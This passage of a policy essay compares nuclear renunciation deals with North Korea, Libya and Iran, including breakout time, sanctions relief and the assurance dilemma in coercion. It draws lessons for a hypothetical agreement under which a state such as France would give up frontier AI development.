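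North Korea would also receive two modern reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the estimated $4.6 billion. The reactors worked as a held-back payment, because their key nuclear parts would arrive only after North Korea had fully accounted for its past plutonium production. North Korea, in turn, would finish dismantling its old plants only when both new reactors were complete. But the builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002, so the reactors remained several years away and gave North Korea only a weak reason to comply.

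The oil probably had more influence at first. Volpe notes that Washington knew the regime's survival briefly depended on energy imports under the agreement.

In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a route to the bomb that the inspectors at Yongbyon weren't watching. The oil deliveries stopped after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

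The freeze still stopped plutonium extraction at Yongbyon for eight years, and the two unfinished reactors decayed so badly that North Korea never completed them. The oil cost the United States about $400 million over that time.

### Libya: nearly everything for an end to sanctions

Libya had much less to surrender. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter in the political scientist Reid Pauly's book on coercion, it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its programme but lacked trained staff. Many of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were useless early models. It had also bought bomb designs, some better centrifuges and uranium gas to feed into them. Libya's leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a weapon, though some historians dismiss the programme as junk.

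In December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its whole nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft removed about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents the following month. Libya kept only a civilian research reactor and what its scientists remembered, so a breakout would have taken years.

Libya's reward was mostly relief from existing penalties. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in April 2004, released about $1.3 billion in frozen Libyan assets that September, and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The United Nations had already ended its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing.

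Libya did try to use the little capacity it had left. In November 2009, it delayed the removal of its last 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was in spent reactor fuel. According to American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, Muammar Qaddafi's son complained that Libya had not received what it expected in return. The uranium left a month later.

In 2011, NATO countries intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Qaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the earlier agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Other governments could reasonably conclude that disarming had not given Qaddafi lasting safety, although a programme that was years from a bomb in 2003 might not have protected him in 2011 either.

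### Iran: a year of breakout time

Iran's bargain came in two stages. Under the first, an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted or converted the 20% uranium it had. In return, it regained $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Two of the instalments, worth $450 million each, depended on progress with the dilution.

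The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time here means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not to build the bomb. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and stored the rest under seal. It also shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and poured concrete into the core of its unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium.

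| Limit in the 2015 agreement | Level | Duration |
|---|---|---:|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium gas | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | 1,044 centrifuges, no uranium | 15 years |
| Extraction of plutonium | None | 15 years |
| Inspectors' watch on centrifuge parts | Continuous | 20 years |
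| Inspectors' watch on uranium ore concentrate | Continuous | 25 years |

The one-year estimate follows from simple arithmetic. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 standard units of enrichment work. The permitted stockpile would have saved about 1,000 of those. 5,060 centrifuges, each doing roughly 0.8 units a year, could do about 4,050 units a year, so the remaining 4,000 would take about 12 months.

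Before the agreement, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Enriching enough of that uranium further for one bomb would have taken only about 1,200 separative work units. The centrifuges could have done this in less than two months, plus the time needed to rearrange them.

Most of the economic relief came in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed the cuts. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted or suspended their main nuclear sanctions. Iran gained access to more than $100 billion in frozen assets, though the US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use only about $50 billion of that. Its oil exports recovered by roughly a million barrels a day, worth about $18 billion a year at $50 a barrel.

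The oil income acted as a hold-back because Iran could lose it again. Under a procedure called snapback, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran. But nobody could take back the $50 billion once Iran had spent it.

The agreement had no way to adjust these benefits as Iran's latency grew. The limit on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stockpile in January 2031. In April 2015, President Obama said the more relevant fear was that advanced centrifuges could cut breakout time almost to zero in years 13 to 15.

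### When the payer left

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump objected that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. American sanctions returned within six months, and Iran's oil exports collapsed.

Iran had stated in the agreement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. It waited a year, then exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

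Iran's retained capacity was supposed to protect it against this kind of default, but didn't. Washington expected sanctions to produce a better agreement before Iran could use its capacity to do much harm. Iran was able to retaliate, but this never restored the sanctions relief. A renouncing state should therefore be cautious about relying on latency as its only security for payment.

Murphy (2026) reports in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. That was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, though the inspectors had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. The United States soon joined the attack, and within 12 days the two countries had destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants.

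The strikes reduced Iran's capacity but also made it much harder to measure. According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), enrichment stopped, but Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and another underground facility. The inspectors therefore can't confirm what remains of the stockpile. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned the next month.

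### Offers for limited or zero enrichment

The two governments have exchanged several offers since talks began in April 2025. Most of the earlier terms come from press reports and may be incomplete.

| Date | Source of the terms | Limits on Iran | Benefits for Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Iran | 3.67% enrichment at first, then a permanent end to high enrichment and export of the highly enriched stockpile | Frozen funds and oil sales at first, then an end to sanctions |
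| May–June 2025 | United States | Limited enrichment until a shared regional plant opened | Help with building power reactors |
| February 2026 | United States | Destruction of the three main sites, surrender of all enriched uranium and no enrichment | Supplies of nuclear fuel |
| February 2026 | Iran | Dilution of the 60% uranium and a pause in enrichment lasting several years | An end to all sanctions |
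| June 2026 | Both | Dilution of the stockpile as a minimum, with enrichment left for later | An end to sanctions, oil sales, frozen funds and a $300 billion reconstruction plan |

The February talks ended without a deal. On 28 February 2026, two days after the last session, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missile and drone attacks and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April.

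In early June, the US and Iran were still negotiating enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). A week later, the US and Iranian presidents signed a 14-point memorandum. American officials dictated its terms to reporters by phone, and Iran had not officially released a text, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S*.

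Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) sets out benefits for Iran in two stages. Before the nuclear talks started, the United States would begin lifting its naval blockade, allow oil exports and make frozen funds available. The end of sanctions and a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion would follow a final agreement, due within 60 days. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, keep its nuclear programme as it was, and dilute its stockpile by a procedure still to be agreed. The early benefits were largely in exchange for reopening the strait, and the $300 billion was partly for war damage, so neither is a price for nuclear latency.

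That month, Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had offered to eliminate its stockpile and accept much stricter inspections than in 2015, according to Век's *Иран предложил США жесткие инспекции и ликвидацию урана* (2026), a Russian news report. But fighting resumed in July, and the deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August.

By October, the American position was unclear. Trump was demanding zero enrichment, while Vance asked only for a "meaningful" reduction in capacity. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that not even a particle of enriched uranium would leave the country (*Iran's enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). He refused to start negotiations until Washington met Iran's conditions. In return for reopening the strait, Iran wanted sanctions waivers, the release of its frozen assets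 and an end to the blockade.

The dispute over exporting the uranium matters in practice because diluting the 440.9 kilograms from 60% to 3.67% inside Iran would leave the country with between seven and nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than 30 times what the 2015 agreement allowed. This stockpile would be fairly harmless if Iran had no working centrifuges, but it would greatly shorten a breakout if Iran rebuilt them. The United States could therefore accept dilution inside Iran more easily if enrichment stayed at zero, and Iran could justify some enrichment more easily if it exported the stockpile.

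The stockpile was still blocking progress in late November, when mediators warned of renewed conflict, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). In the most recent statement, on 6 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that his country was ready to negotiate but didn't trust the United States, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He wants Washington to meet seven Iranian demands, or at least take steps to build confidence before technical talks about them.

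### Why a concession must end the pressure

Araghchi's complaint illustrates what Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target expects to avoid punishment by giving in, but making a threat more believable can also make punishment look inevitable. Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, despite the country's power. He also finds that US national security strategies since 1987 contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances.

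A little algebra shows the problem, although Pauly doesn't put it this way. Let S be the harm from punishment and C the cost of conceding. Let c be the chance of punishment if the target refuses, and q the chance of punishment even if it concedes. Conceding is worthwhile only if

**C < (c − q) × S**

Suppose the target would lose 100 from the punishment and 30 from the concession. If c is 50% and q is 10%, the right-hand side is 40, so the target should concede. A military build-up might raise c to 90%, but if it also raised q to 70%, the right-hand side would fall to 20 and the target should refuse. Doubling the punishment would bring it back to 40. Pauly similarly accepts that targets will concede despite a higher risk of being punished anyway when the consequences of refusing are severe.

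Pauly gives three reasons why a state that concedes may still expect punishment. The coercing state may have other demands, other countries may want to punish the target for their own reasons, and the concession may reveal wrongdoing that invites new threats. The coercing state can respond by tying each punishment to a single demand, showing that it can restrain its allies and domestic hawks, and telling the target what the coercing state already knows.

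Libya gives this argument some support. In Pauly's account, American threats were as believable in March 2003, when Libya still refused to disarm, as in December, when it agreed, but the assurance had changed, although many American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Qaddafi into disarming. From 1998, UN sanctions had applied to Lockerbie and American sanctions to weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time. The 2003 talks were secret, which kept out Israeli leaders and hawkish American advisers, and British and American spies showed Libya how much they knew. Qaddafi hesitated after seeing the captured Saddam Hussein on television, and it took another phone call to persuade him to go ahead.

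One case can't separate the effect of assurance from the effects of everything else that changed that year. Libya's leaders also had more time to absorb what had happened in Iraq. Still, their hesitation after Saddam's capture is hard to explain if fear alone drove the decision.

Iran has had all three of Pauly's reasons for doubt. The United States left the 2015 agreement partly over missiles and armed groups, which the agreement didn't cover. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before a scheduled round of talks, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still promising to topple the Iranian government in October 2026. An honest account of the missing uranium could also show attackers where to strike. Even a generous payment may not be enough if Iran's leaders expect attacks to continue.

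A renouncing state might face a milder form of this problem. Suppose the United States threatened to stop selling chips to France unless France gave up frontier AI. If France agreed, the United States might still restrict chip sales over a French tax on American technology companies. France would have more reason to sign if the agreement allowed chip restrictions only for breaches of the renunciation and left the tax to separate trade talks.

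### Whether less latency earned more

The difference between Libya's and Iran's compensation reveals little about the effect of what each country kept. Libya gave up nearly everything and recovered about $1.3 billion in frozen assets, while Iran kept 5,060 working centrifuges and gained free use of about $50 billion. This comparison suggests the opposite of the simple discount, but Iran's economy was more than ten times the size of Libya's and its programme was far more advanced, so Iran had more to give up and its rivals had more to fear.

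Comparing agreements with a single country is more useful, because the state and its rivals stay the same. North Korea, for example, reached another agreement in 2007, after its first nuclear test.

| Negotiation | Smaller concession | Benefit | Larger concession | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Freeze the plutonium plants | Oil worth about $400 million over eight years | Dismantle the plants and account for past production | Two reactors worth about $4.6 billion, never completed |
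| North Korea, 2007 | Shut and seal Yongbyon | 50,000 tons of oil | Disable the plants and declare all programmes | Aid worth up to 950,000 tons of oil |
| Iran, 2014 and 2016 | Pause, with a breakout time of two to three months | About $7 billion in six months | Accept a breakout time of about a year | About $50 billion in usable funds, plus renewed oil sales |

In all three cases, the state was offered more for keeping less latency. This is consistent with the discount but doesn't prove the discount set the amounts. Negotiators often save the largest benefit for last to keep the other side complying, whatever the final concession is worth. Iran's interim pause was also temporary, while the later limits lasted at least ten years. North Korea never completed the larger concession in either agreement. Volpe cites its reluctance to disable its programme in 2007 as an example of how a more advanced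 programme makes renunciation harder.

The benefits are also difficult to count. Nearly all of Iran's $50 billion and Libya's $1.3 billion already belonged to them, so the paying states were mostly returning money rather than spending their own. If a rival freezes $50 billion of a state's money and later releases it in exchange for a concession, that state is no richer than before the dispute, but it is $50 billion richer than it would be under continued sanctions. The same payment can therefore look like generous compensation or none, depending on the baseline.

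Threats also make it hard to infer the price of a concession from the payment. Iran may have accepted the 2015 limits for the money, to avoid an attack, or both. If avoiding an attack was worth $30 billion to Iran, for example, then $50 billion in benefits bought a concession that would otherwise have cost $80 billion. No one outside the Iranian government could observe that value, and Iran's leaders may not have agreed on it.

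The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Pauly counts at least 21 times that states threatened sanctions or force to stop nuclear proliferation, and only a few led to a detailed bargain. Agreements exist only where one side offered at least the minimum the other would accept, so the record leaves out states whose latency made a deal impossible. A proper test would need many similar states that received different offers for different breakout times, and nuclear history doesn't include them.

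### What transfers to AI

The two-stage bargain with Iran would transfer well to AI. A six-month interim agreement let each side test the other at little risk before making larger commitments. France could pause its largest training runs for six months while inspectors learned how to measure its capacity. In return, other states would pay it in instalments that they could stop.

Iran's sealed centrifuges are a reasonable model for surplus chips. Iran could have reinstalled them, but inspectors would have noticed the broken seals, and the work would have taken time. Sealing the chips would give France some insurance against a default without leaving them available for a secret training run. They would lose value faster than centrifuges, though.

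North Korea's switch to uranium shows the risk of limiting only one part of latency. An AI agreement that covered chips but not research could push a state towards more efficient training methods, which are harder for inspectors to detect.

The Iranian agreement could be precise largely because it dealt with uranium. Fixed limits on Iran's centrifuges and stockpile gave a fairly stable breakout time, whereas an AI agreement would have to keep tightening its limit on chips. Iran could give up its surplus uranium for good by shipping it to Russia, but France couldn't prove that it had given up its model weights.

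Uranium enrichment also gave other governments a series of warnings. Inspectors could report when Iran's enrichment level passed 3.67%, 20% and 60%, and each step brought the country measurably closer to a bomb. A secret AI training run produces no comparable material for inspectors to weigh. Inspectors could watch for unusual chip use, but they might not know how capable the model was until someone tested it.

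Paying France would probably take more actual money than paying Iran did, because France's partners have no sanctions on it to lift and no frozen French billions to return. They could create a similar benefit by cutting off its chip supply and offering to restore it, but France would then have to wonder whether they would cut off the supply again after it had given up its own programme.
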